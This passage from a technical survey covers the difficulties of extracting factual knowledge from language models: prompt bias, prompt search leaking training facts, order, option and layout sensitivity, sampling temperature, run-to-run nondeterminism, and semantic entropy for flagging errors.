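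AutoPrompt scored zero on the random network, but this does not rule out that its prompts exploit the training facts. Random weights make the search for prompts harder, and a prompt may exploit those facts better with a trained model. For six relations, AutoPrompt's prompts made the trained BERT give the most common answer more than 95 per cent of the time. Shin and colleagues had barred proper nouns and training answers from the prompts to prevent this, but they acknowledged that the prompts often just made the majority answer more likely. For musical genre, the prompt was "[S] freaking genre orchestra fiction acid [O]", to which BERT nearly always answers "jazz". Accuracy rose from 0.8 per cent with LAMA's template to 55.3 per cent, which is also what OptiPrompt achieved with the random network.

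An ordinary English prompt can have the same effect. BERT answered "bishop" for 9.5 per cent of subjects when given LAMA's template, "has the position of ___". The share rose to 50.9 per cent with a paraphrase from Jiang and colleagues that inserts "a" before the blank. Only 27.3 per cent of the correct answers are "bishop".

Zhong and colleagues also divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact is easy if at least one of three systems can predict it from the training facts: the program that counts words in names, a BERT retrained after all its weights were randomized, or a BERT retrained after only its word embeddings were randomized.

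| BERT-base, per cent correct | LAMA's templates | Best single prompt from Jiang and colleagues | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard facts (23,493) | 24.3 | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.0 |
| Easy facts (10,546) | 41.5 | 47.0 | 68.2 | 75.6 |
| All facts | 31.1 | 34.1 | 42.2 | 48.6 |

AutoPrompt's gain over LAMA's templates falls from 11 points overall to 2.4 on the hard facts. Its overall score is slightly lower here than Shin and colleagues reported, probably because of a difference in vocabulary. OptiPrompt's gain falls from 17.5 points to 8.7, so it probably does recover some facts that the other prompts miss. However, the split between easy and hard facts is rough, because three systems cannot find every pattern in the training facts. The hard set still includes "Apple Store Online is owned by Apple", for example. Some of the easy facts may also be stored in BERT, since it got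 41.5 per cent of them right with LAMA's templates, which nobody tuned on these training facts. Subtracting the random network's 19.9 per cent from BERT's 50.8 therefore does not isolate BERT's knowledge.

The results for individual relations show that the lower-bound argument is sometimes right. LAMA's template for citizenship, "[S] is [O] citizen", never produced a right answer, because the right answer is a country name, as in "Norway citizen", and BERT predicted adjectives such as "Danish" instead. "[S] is a citizen of [O]" raised accuracy to 41.5 per cent, and to 31.9 per cent on the hard facts. For place of birth, none of the three methods improved on LAMA's 21.1 per cent. "Was born in" is already natural English, and no city is common enough in the training facts to be worth guessing every time. A randomly initialised BERT trained on those facts got only 6.4 per cent of birthplaces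 right.

*Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of factual probing, left open how much of the gain from optimising prompts comes from knowledge the prompts leak. It recommended that evaluations account for the distribution of answers in the test set.

### Taking the subject away

A hand-written template has no training facts to learn from, but it can still favour some answers. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested for this prompt bias in BERT-large by removing the subject:

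1. They gave BERT a complete prompt, such as "Steve Jobs was born in ___", for every subject in a dataset, and recorded how often each answer came up.
2. They hid the subject as well, leaving "___ was born in ___", and recorded the probabilities for the second blank. These can depend only on the prompt.
3. They measured how closely the two sets of figures agreed.

BERT's answers about thousands of real people and places correlated with the answers it gave when the prompt named no subject. The correlation was above 0.6 for more than half of the relations, whether the prompts were LAMA's templates, mined prompts or AutoPrompt's.

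That could be harmless. If a third of the people in a dataset were born in London, a model with accurate information would often answer "London", but so would a person guessing sensibly about an unfamiliar name. To separate these cases, Cao and colleagues built a second dataset, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations but with every answer to a relation equally common. The most common answer to a relation was right for only 1.7 per cent of its facts on average, compared with 22.0 per cent in LAMA. BERT's most frequent answer still made up 27.1 per cent of its predictions on WIKI-UNI, compared with 31.1 per cent on LAMA, while its accuracy fell from 30.4 per cent on LAMA to 16.5 per cent on WIKI-UNI.

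The fall in accuracy probably has more than one cause. Giving every answer equal weight brings in more obscure cities, and BERT probably retained less about them. BERT's repetition of a favourite answer is better evidence of bias, because a model that relied mainly on information about each subject would have given more varied answers.

Prompt bias also explains some of the gains from prompt search. Cao and colleagues compared each prompt's subject-free answers with the right answers in LAMA using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence was 12.27 for LAMA's templates, 10.40 for mined prompts and 10.27 for AutoPrompt's, while accuracy was 30.4, 39.5 and 40.4 per cent respectively. One of the mined prompts for where a person worked, "[S] was born in [O]", scored 40.3 per cent, while "[S] used to work in [O]"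 scored 11.0. Some people work where they were born, but a prompt about birth is only an indirect test of what a model has retained about careers. Its subject-free answers happened to fit LAMA's list of workplaces much better, with a divergence of 2.2 instead of 19.1.

Worked examples in a prompt can also show a model what type of answer to give, such as a city, while hardly helping it choose the right one. When Cao and colleagues put ten solved examples before each question, none of them containing the right answer, BERT's accuracy rose from 30.4 to 36.2 per cent. They then ranked the right answer only against candidates of the same type. With the examples, its rank improved for 33 per cent of the questions, worsened for 31 per cent and stayed the same for the rest.

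Cao and colleagues described BERT's answers as "guided guessing" and doubted that such models could serve as reliable knowledge bases. The description fits the many answers that merely follow the prompt's bias. It seems too strong for the facts that BERT gets right against that bias, and an accuracy of 16.5 per cent on WIKI-UNI is far above what a constant guess would achieve.

### A worked example with birthplaces

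The same comparison can be used to correct individual answers. Suppose a birthplace prompt gives four cities the following probabilities, in per cent. The figures are invented, and other places share the remaining probability.

| Subject | London | Paris | Warsaw | Oslo | First choice | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 20 | 2 | 2 | London | – |
| Marie Curie | 30 | 25 | 20 | 1 | London | Warsaw |
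| A Norwegian politician | 32 | 12 | 2 | 16 | London | Oslo |
| A London painter | 48 | 18 | 1 | 1 | London | London |
| An unknown clerk | 40 | 20 | 2 | 2 | London | None |

An extractor that stores the most probable answer would record four people born in London. The correction subtracts the subject-free log probability from the ordinary one:

corrected score = log p(city | subject, prompt) − log p(city | prompt)

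Curie's name makes Warsaw ten times as probable as it was without a subject, so Warsaw scores log(20/2), or about 2.3. Paris scores log(25/20), about 0.2, and London log(30/40), about −0.3. These scores change her ranking from London, Paris, Warsaw to Warsaw, Paris, London. London stays first for the painter because the painter's name made it more likely. The clerk's name changed nothing, so every score is zero, and "London" in that entry would come entirely from the prompt. A builder could use these scores to decide which answers to leave out.

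The correction rewards any answer whose probability rises sharply, even if that probability remains very small. If Curie's name raised some village from 0.001 to 0.02 per cent, the village would rank above Warsaw. A builder therefore has to exclude very improbable answers or subtract only part of the subject-free score, and both options add a setting to choose. The correction can also remove useful information. If many people in the knowledge base were born in London, a preference for London makes the guesses more accurate on average, even though it reflects nothing specific to any one person.

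### Clues in the subject's name

Removing the subject from a prompt cannot expose guesses based on the subject's name, because it removes the clue too. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, give the example of the actor Jean Marais. If BERT treats either "Jean" or "Marais" as a common French name, a correct answer about him does not show that it has retained a fact about him. In the worked example, a Norwegian-sounding surname could have raised Oslo's probability in the same way, and the correction would have strengthened that guess.

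LAMA-UHN (for "unhelpful names") is a version of LAMA that leaves out questions whose names give away the answer. One filter removes questions where the answer appears in the subject's name, and the other removes questions about people whose names BERT links to the answer. Zhong and colleagues report that BERT-base, using LAMA's templates, scores 31.1 per cent on the full set and 21.8 per cent on the filtered one. That is slightly worse than always guessing the most common answer for each relation, which scores 23.8 per cent on the filtered set. OptiPrompt reached 38.4 per cent, but it had also learned from training facts. The filtering may be too strict for measuring knowledge, since BERT could have retained a fact about Jean Marais as well as recognising his name, and we can't tell from a correct answer which of the two produced it.

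### Prompt and model share a language

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Can Prompt Probe Pretrained Language Models?*, analyze these problems using causal inference, which tries to separate the effect of one thing on another from influences they share. An experimenter wants to measure the effect of the model on its test score, but ordinary habits of language shape both the model's training text and the experimenter's prompt. A model can therefore score well because it has retained the facts, or because the prompt resembles its training text. Cao and colleagues call the second route a backdoor path.

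One study tested four models with at least five equivalent prompts for each of 32 relations. On the relation between people and the languages they speak, BERT-large scored from 3.9 to 65.4 per cent depending on the prompt. Averaged over all the relations, it scored 23.5 per cent with the worst prompts and 46.7 per cent with the best. The ranking of the four models changed with the prompt on 31 of the 32 relations, so a comparison between models can depend on which one the prompt suits.

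The name used for the subject also affects the answer. BERT-large gave Berlin as the birthplace of "Einstein" but Vienna as that of "Albert Einstein", and Washington as the capital of "the U.S." but Chicago as the capital of "America". When the researchers tried up to five names for each subject, on average fewer than 40 per cent of the answers stayed the same across all of them. The third backdoor path they identify is the choice of facts. Many tests draw on Wikipedia or its offshoots, which favours models trained heavily on Wikipedia.

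Their remedy for the prompt's influence is to average over prompts:

P(score | do(model)) = Σ P(score | model, prompt) × P(prompt)

The term "do(model)" means that the experimenter sets the model independently of everything else, and the sum runs over the possible prompts. The experimenter still has to decide which prompts to include and how much weight, P(prompt), to give each. Averaging also doesn't remove any preference that all the prompts share. For example, if every prompt about birthplaces favours London, the average will too.

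### Training the bias away

Yang, He and colleagues (2024) try to correct the model instead. In *UniArk*, they first measured how often a model gives LAMA's right answer when the prompt contains no subject, which should almost never happen. With LAMA's templates and no tuning, the rate was 5.2 per cent. It rose to 13.1 per cent when they trained the whole model on the task, and to 15.9 per cent when they used P-tuning, which learns prompt vectors much as OptiPrompt does.

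UniArk adds small trainable layers to the model and leaves the original weights unchanged. One part of its training pushes the model to give its leading candidates equal probability when the subject or the object is hidden. Another part runs each prompt with "It is true that" and with "It is false that" in front, then subtracts one result from the other, so that any preference the template creates equally in both cases cancels out. Yang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write a larger set of paraphrases, about 38 per relation, to test the method on wordings that were not used in training. They report that UniArk improved accuracy and paraphrase consistency on unfamiliar prompts.

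Adding new layers is useful for building a model that answers questions well. It is less suitable for recording the knowledge in an existing model, because the new layers learn from facts the builder supplies, and the resulting knowledge base describes the altered model. Subtracting the subject-free score afterwards does not change the model, and the builder can publish the answers both before and after the correction.

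Experiments on BERT and similar models do not establish how strong prompt bias is in the instruction-tuned chat models from which people now extract knowledge. Unlike BERT, which had to fill the blank with some word, a chat model can decline to answer. Searches like AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt also need a model's gradients, which companies that offer a model only as an online service do not provide. But a builder who revises an ordinary prompt until it does well on a set of known facts is doing a slower search, and can also fit the prompt to the common answers.

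A builder can easily adapt the test of removing the subject to a chat model by asking where "this person" was born and seeing whether the model declines or names a city. Asking the same question about invented people with Italian, Polish or Norwegian names would test whether the model guesses from names. If it places many of the invented Italians in Rome, then answering "Rome" for an obscure real Italian is weak evidence that it has retained anything about that person.

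## The order and layout of the prompt

Besides wording the question, anyone writing a prompt has to choose the order of any worked examples, the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, and the separator between a label such as "Answer" and the text after it. These choices don't change the meaning of the question. Most experiments on them use classification tasks or exam questions, so their figures are only a rough guide to how the choices affect the extraction of facts such as birthplaces.

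### The order of worked examples

The prompt that Cohen and colleagues used to get an object, such as Marie Curie's birthplace, contains eight worked examples, which can be arranged in 40,320 orders. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tested all 24 orders of four examples. Each example was a phrase from a film review labelled positive or negative, and the model had to label new phrases. Depending on the order, a model's accuracy ranged from about chance to more than 85 per cent.

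Accuracy varied less with larger models on some tasks. The largest GPT-3 averaged 93.9 per cent on the film reviews with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, but on the Subj task it averaged 71.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 7.3. Adding examples raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the spread. Orders that worked well with one model did not carry over to others. One order gave 88.7 per cent accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6 per cent with the next size down.

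Most of the bad orders failed because the model gave too many inputs the same label. This is prompt bias again, and *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) proposes a correction similar to subtracting the subject-free score. The builder runs the prompt, including its examples, with a neutral input such as "N/A", then divides the probabilities for the real input by those for the neutral one.

With four examples, this calibration raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy on AG News, where the model sorts news stories by topic, from 61.0 to 85.9 per cent. The standard deviation across choices of examples fell from 10.9 points to 1.3. On TREC, where the model sorts questions by type, accuracy with eight examples rose from 45.6 to 66.9 per cent, but the standard deviation grew from 4.0 to 6.5. Lu and colleagues also found that calibration made GPT-2 more accurate but still left a wide spread between orders. The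 division removes a constant bias towards one answer, but the order of the examples presumably also affects how the model treats particular inputs.

"N/A" is not always neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of a task that asks whether a sentence answers a question. If the sentence and the question are both "N/A", they match, which pushes the model towards "yes", so the correction introduces a new bias.

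Lu and colleagues also looked for good orders without using an answer key. They had the model write its own test inputs and favoured orders that spread its answers evenly across the labels, which improved accuracy by 13 per cent in relative terms. This makes sense when the labels are about equally common, but it would be a poor rule for birthplaces, since there is no reason to expect as many people from Oslo as from London.

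*Order Matters* (2025) compares the effect of reordering a set of examples with the effect of choosing different ones. It reports that order is still significant and that universally good orders are hard to find.

### The order of the options

If a model has given two birthplaces for the same person and is asked to choose between them, its answer may depend on which city comes first. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) call a model's tendency to pick certain option labels "selection bias". They tested 20 models, partly on MMLU, a collection of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. They moved the right answer to the same position in every question. A Llama model with 30 billion parameters scored 68.2 per cent when the right answer was always A and 41.2 per cent when it was always D. GPT-3.5 did best with C, at 74.2 per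 cent, and worst with D, at 60.9 per cent.

They measured the bias as the standard deviation of four accuracies, one each for the questions whose right answer is A, B, C and D. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU it was 5.5 points. It stayed at 5.1 when they scrambled the letters, so that B might label the first option, and fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model write out its choice. They concluded that the letters mattered more than the positions, although several other models kept a marked bias without letters. Telling GPT-3.5 that the options had been shuffled did not help (6.1), and asking it to reason step by step helped only a little (4.5).

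Rotating the options works better. Suppose a model has to choose Marie Curie's birthplace from three cities. The figures are invented probabilities, given as rounded percentages.

| Order | A | B | C | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris 46 | Warsaw 38 | Vienna 15 | Paris |
| 2 | Warsaw 67 | Vienna 13 | Paris 20 | Warsaw |
| 3 | Vienna 33 | Paris 25 | Warsaw 42 | Warsaw |

Each city appears once under each letter. The corrected probability of a city is its average over the n orders:

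p(city) = (1/n) × Σ p(letter of that city in order k)

This gives Warsaw 49 per cent, Paris 30 and Vienna 21. A builder who had used only the first order would have stored Paris.

Rotation multiplies the number of questions by the number of options, so Zheng and colleagues also devised a cheaper method, PriDe, which estimates how far the model leans towards each letter:

lean(letter) ∝ exp(average over the orders of log p(letter))

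In the example, the lean is 50 per cent towards A and 25 per cent each towards B and C. Dividing the first row by these figures and rescaling gives Warsaw 50, Paris 30 and Vienna 20, so the first order alone yields the right answer. PriDe estimates the lean on a small share of the questions and applies it to the rest. It assumes that the lean towards a letter doesn't depend on which option has that letter. This is exactly true of the invented figures but only roughly true of real models. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, full rotation cut the bias from 5.5 points to 1.1 with four times the computation, and PriDe cut it to 2.8 with 1.15 times the computation.

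PriDe needs the model's probabilities, which many online services do not provide. *GYROval* (2026) argues that without them, rotating or shuffling the options is the only workable remedy. Zheng and colleagues got around this for GPT-3.5 by sampling 100 answers to estimate each set of probabilities, but rotating the options is simpler than drawing that many samples.

A low bias score does not mean that the answers are stable. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) shows that when every option appears equally often under every letter, the spread in how often a model picks each letter splits exactly into two parts:

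spread = flip rate × positional skew

The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen option changes with the order. The skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions are distributed across the letters. Questions with a stable answer add nothing to the overall spread because the chosen option appears under each letter equally often. If 20 per cent of the answers flip and the skew among them is 15 points, the overall spread is 3 points. A model that favours no letter would have a spread of zero however often its answers flipped.

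### Have newer models outgrown it?

Changing the order of the answer options usually makes little difference on questions that are easy for the model. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports on eight models that took the American law school admission test with the options in their original order and then shuffled. On 1,037 practice questions, GPT-5 scored 98.8 and 98.7 per cent, and only five of its marks changed. Across the leading models, which included Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, between 0.5 and 6.2 per cent of marks changed. For small models the share was 25 to 30 per cent, but gains and losses were about equal, so their overall accuracy barely moved.

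However, a model that gets nearly everything right has few answers left to change. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study by Tamba, which tested four commercial models and detected position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60 and 95 per cent. The leading models' LSAT scores are above that range.

An option's position can still matter a great deal when a recent model has little information to answer from. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) tested three models on the options of 400 legal questions without the questions, putting the right option in each of the four positions in turn. The spread between positions was 0.528 for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, which averaged about 36 per cent accuracy, and 0.085 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which averaged about 50 per cent. Tamba's lower limit is therefore not a general rule. The bias also depended more on an option's position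 than on its letter, the reverse of what Zheng and colleagues had found in most older models.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers policy choices, which have no answer key. On two-option questions about arms control, with the options in random order, the GPT model chose the second option 62 per cent of the time, Claude 55 per cent and Gemini 50 per cent. On another set of two-option questions, all three were within half a percentage point of an even split.

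Zheng and colleagues had noticed that PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence. The recent results fit this observation, and uncertain answers are also the easiest to change by rewording the prompt.

### Separators, capitals and spaces

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the instructions, the examples and their order fixed and changed only the layout, such as the capitals in a label, the colon or line break after it, the space between fields and the numbering of options. One format might have "Passage:" where another has "PASSAGE" and a new line. The 53 tasks were all classification or multiple choice, and the models were three sizes of Llama 2, two 7-billion-parameter versions of Falcon, and GPT-3.5.

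The gap that people quote from this work, 76 accuracy points between the best and worst formats, is an extreme result from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. With ten random formats per task, the median gap was 7.5 points, although a fifth of the tasks had gaps of at least 15 points in every Llama 2 setting. GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Trying more formats can widen the gap but never narrow it, so ten formats give a lower bound on the full range.

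Layout could also change which model scored higher. If one of the two larger Llama 2 models beat the other by at least two points in one format, it had a 14 per cent chance of losing by at least two points in another. Sclar and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a range of scores over several formats, and provide a search method that estimates the range without testing every format on every question.

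They mostly scored the models by comparing the probabilities of the permitted answers, a method that Hua and colleagues later showed can exaggerate sensitivity. The gaps were even larger when they checked whether the written output began with the right answer, but that test is also rigid. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results do not establish how much a separator affects a current model.

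Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, compared layout directly with paraphrase. Their index takes a set of N equivalent prompts x₁ to x_N, records the model's response y to each, and measures how much the probability of each response changes when another prompt replaces its own:

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |log p(yⱼ | xᵢ) − log p(yⱼ | xⱼ)| ÷ (tokens in yⱼ)

POSIX is the average of ψ over all the sets. It is zero if each response is equally probable under every version of the prompt.

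Each question had 20 layouts, 20 paraphrases and 20 versions with spelling errors. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, layout had the largest effect in all eight models, which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The base version of Mistral scored 1.22 for layout and 0.11 for paraphrases, which means that a new layout typically changed the probability of a response by a factor of 3.4 per token, and a paraphrase by a factor of 1.1. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, paraphrases had the largest effect in six of the eight models. The chat version of Llama 2 scored 0.66 for paraphrases and 0.16 for layout.

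Asking a model to write out a birthplace is closer to Alpaca than to MMLU, so wording probably matters more to a builder than layout. But POSIX also rises when the model gives the same answer with lower probability, so it doesn't measure how many stored facts would change. Adding one worked example usually lowered POSIX. On MMLU, the layout score fell from 1.22 to 0.20 for the base Mistral, but only from 1.46 to 1.39 for the instruction-tuned version.

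### Leaving out the question

Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, avoid the choice of wording by having none. To get Einstein's year of birth, they give the model "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein" and let it continue. The prompt consists only of subjects x and objects y from known facts, followed by the new subject:

x₁ y₁ x₂ y₂ … xₙ yₙ x

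In their standard version, n is 50, the pairs are chosen at random, and a single space separates all the items. This removes the template, the instruction and the labels, as well as hints in the wording. For example, they point out that "is elected" makes "president" a more likely answer than "professor", whoever the subject is.

They compared this method with written prompts on 12 relations and four open models. When an answer counted as right if it appeared in the model's next few words, the pairs retrieved 61 per cent of facts, human-written prompts 45 per cent, and prompts mined from text 32 per cent. They then had the model rank the right object against 99 others by probability, which removes most of the advantage of knowing what form the answer should take. The scores rose to 78, 71 and 50 per cent, and the pairs' lead over human-written prompts shrank from 16 points to 7.

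Some of the remaining lead is due to the weakness of the written prompts, which had no worked examples. Wu and colleagues picked them at random from an earlier collection that includes "[S] means" as a way of asking what kind of thing something is. For one relation, "original broadcaster", they also put written prompts between the subjects and objects of the 50 examples, and the plain space did as well or, for some models, better. So the examples seem to matter much more than the wording, which has little effect when there are 50 of them.

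The builder has to choose the examples instead. Wu and colleagues tested how many example pairs were needed, using the birth years of Nobel laureates. With more pairs, accuracy rose and results varied less across five random draws. The better models needed fewer pairs to get near their best score.

Whether the pairs are true also matters. In a list of 200 laureates, Mistral gave the right years an average probability of about 0.85. Replacing 40 of the pairs with invented people hardly affected the others, but giving 40 real laureates the wrong year sharply lowered the probabilities of the right years for nearby laureates in the list. The method therefore needs checked facts for every relation, which a builder exploring an unfamiliar subject may not have.

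The choice of pairs also defines the relation. "France Paris Spain Madrid" could mean either capitals or largest cities, and adding "Australia Canberra" rules out largest cities. The pairs can also reintroduce prompt bias. If 20 of 50 footballers in the prompt are midfielders, the model can see which answer is common. Fifty pairs can be arranged in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways. Wu and colleagues order them at random, which prevents a builder from picking an order that gives flattering results, but the answers can still depend on the order.

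They applied the method to 49 open models and found that chat versions nearly always scored lower than their base models. They interpreted this as a loss of extractable knowledge. Another possible explanation is that chat training makes a model worse at continuing a bare list, in which case the method understates how much knowledge chat models retain.

Wu and colleagues note that a model that continues "France Paris Spain Madrid Germany" with "Berlin" has linked Germany to Berlin as France is linked to Paris, but has not shown that it can name the link. If someone building a knowledge base stores the result as (Berlin, capital of, Germany), "Germany" comes from the prompt and "Berlin" from the model, but the builder supplies "capital of".

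## Sampling settings and repeated runs

A language model can give two different birthplaces for the same person when it receives the same prompt twice. The usual cause is random sampling, but answers can still vary between runs with sampling turned off.

### What temperature does

Before softmax turns the score yᵢ of each possible next word i into a probability, the software divides it by the temperature T:

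p(i) = exp(yᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(yⱼ/T)

Suppose a model has only three candidates for Marie Curie's birthplace, with the invented scores below. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the scores are 7.39, 4.48 and 1.65, totaling 13.52. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores to 4, 3 and 1, and the exponentials become 54.60, 20.09 and 2.72, totaling 77.40 (after rounding). Dividing each exponential by its total gives the probabilities.

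| City | Score | Per cent at temperature 1 | Per cent at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 2.0 | 54.7 | 70.5 |
| Paris | 1.5 | 33.1 | 25.9 |
| Vienna | 0.5 | 12.2 | 3.5 |

Warsaw is the most likely answer at both temperatures, but a builder who stores a single sampled answer has a 45 per cent chance of storing a wrong city at temperature 1 and a 29 per cent chance at 0.5. Over 1,000 subjects with the same scores, the lower setting would prevent about 160 errors. If the builder instead stores every city that appears at least once in three samples, Vienna is stored 32 per cent of the time at temperature 1 and 10 per cent at 0.5. Lowering the temperature improves accuracy only when the most likely answer is right, because if Paris had the top score, Paris would be stored more often.

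At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the highest-scoring word each time, which is called greedy decoding. Builders cannot always choose the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 does not let users set it.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same answer

A model's output can vary between runs even at temperature zero, although in theory greedy decoding returns the same text every time. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 81.2 per cent of the European history questions and 50 per cent of the college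 mathematics questions. Its full text was identical in all ten runs for only 9.1 per cent of the history questions and none of the mathematics questions. Across the models and tasks, accuracy differed by up to 15 per cent between the best and worst runs.

The study's larger figure, a gap of up to 70 per cent between "best possible" and "worst possible" performance, can arise even when accuracy barely changes from run to run. The best possible score counts a question as right if the model answered it correctly in any of the ten runs, and the worst possible score counts it as right only if the model did so in all ten. A model that made a new random guess among four options in every run would score about 94 per cent on the first measure and almost zero on the second, while its accuracy in each run stayed near 25 per cent. The widest gap came from Mixtral, an open model, on college mathematics,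 where its scores of 75 and 3 per cent, with a median accuracy of 31.5 per cent, look much like the results of guessing.

Atil and colleagues could only speculate about the cause, since they reached the models through online services. When they ran the smaller Llama 3 on their own machines without the usual optimisations for speed, its output was the same every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives a fuller explanation, which starts with rounding. Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

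A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the batch size affects how its programs divide long sums into parts. The scores that a model gives to possible next words after a prompt about Marie Curie can therefore vary slightly with how busy the service is. If two words are almost tied, this difference can change which one ranks first, and the model then computes all the later words from a different text.

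Thinking Machines Lab argues that, in ordinary use of a language model, this variation between runs comes from other people's requests to the same server, which a user cannot control. It rejects the common explanation that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor (GPU) 1,000 times gives exactly the same numbers, and a server that receives exactly the same set of requests also repeats its output.

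To measure the effect, the company gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

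The two birthplaces are compatible, though exact matching would count them as different. The outputs diverged late, which suggests that short answers are less likely than long ones to vary between runs, although this is only one prompt. Atil and colleagues also found that answers were less stable when outputs were longer.

The solution is to make the server's programs add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical, but the server was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the time for 1,000 short outputs rose from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 with an improved version. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted the method. Outputs can still differ between types of GPU, according to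 *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), which proposes a way to make them identical.

Exact repetition makes an extraction easier to check, but it doesn't make the answer any better supported. A model can return the same birthplace on every run even when another birthplace is nearly as probable.

### Answer frequency as a sign of confidence

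Random sampling can reveal such near-ties, which a single stored answer would hide. If a builder runs the same question many times, the share of samples that give an answer estimates the probability of that answer. In the example, about 55 of 100 samples at temperature 1 would be Warsaw, and Paris would also appear often.

The estimate is rough with few samples. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the answer's probability and n is the number of samples. For an answer with a probability of 55 per cent, ten samples give a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The frequency of an answer also depends on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the same model with the same scores would output Warsaw about 71 times in 100. A knowledge base that reports the frequency of an answer as a measure of confidence therefore also has to report the temperature.

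Another difficulty is deciding which answers to count together. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group them by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, which another language model judges. Semantic entropy then measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups c:

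semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × log P(c)

P(c) is the total probability of the answers in a group. When a service does not provide probabilities, the share of samples in the group can be used as an estimate. Suppose ten samples consist of "Warsaw" four times, "She was born in Warsaw" three times, "Paris" twice and "She was born in Paris" once. Treated as four different strings, they have an entropy of 1.28, using natural logarithms. Grouped by meaning, they split seven to three and the entropy is 0.61. If all ten meant Warsaw, the grouped entropy would be zero.

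Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples at temperature 1 to predict whether a separate answer, generated at temperature 0.1, was wrong. They tested six models on five sets of questions and measured success by AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen right answer looks more certain than a randomly chosen wrong one. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which ignores meaning, and 0.5 for random guessing. It is useful for flagging doubtful entries, but the wrong answer looks more certain in about a fifth of pairs of right and wrong answers.

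Grouping answers by meaning also requires deciding how much detail matters. A Llama 2 model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as doubtful. A builder who stores only years would want them in the same group.

Longer texts need an extra step. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and divided the biographies into 150 claims. Regenerating a sentence didn't test the claim in it, because the new sentence might be about the person's family instead of their profession. They had a model write questions that each claim would answer, then sampled answers to those questions. The same problem arises when a prompt requests a list of facts about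 a person. If a birthplace is missing from a second list, the model may just have listed something else.

### Errors that repeat

Semantic entropy is designed to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They caution that it does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training text. Semantic entropy is low in that case, just as it is when the model is consistently right.

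Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied these errors. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer. As models in the Qwen and Llama families grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. Repeated sampling may therefore catch a smaller share of larger models' mistakes.

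The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples and 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The low figures follow largely from the definition of self-consistent errors, because when all the samples agree, entropy is at its minimum and no correct answer can have a lower value. Classifiers that read the models' hidden states also did worse on self-consistent errors. When Tan and colleagues trained and tested these classifiers on the same dataset, their scores fell from between 0.86 and 0.96 to between 0.75 and 0.86. This drop is more informative because the definition doesn't require it. Self-consistent errors therefore seem to resemble knowledge inside the model as well as in its output.

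A second model can help expose self-consistent errors. A larger Llama model consistently made the same errors on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made self-consistent errors. A record of what the Qwen model affirms should still include these errors, because they are legitimate extracted beliefs.

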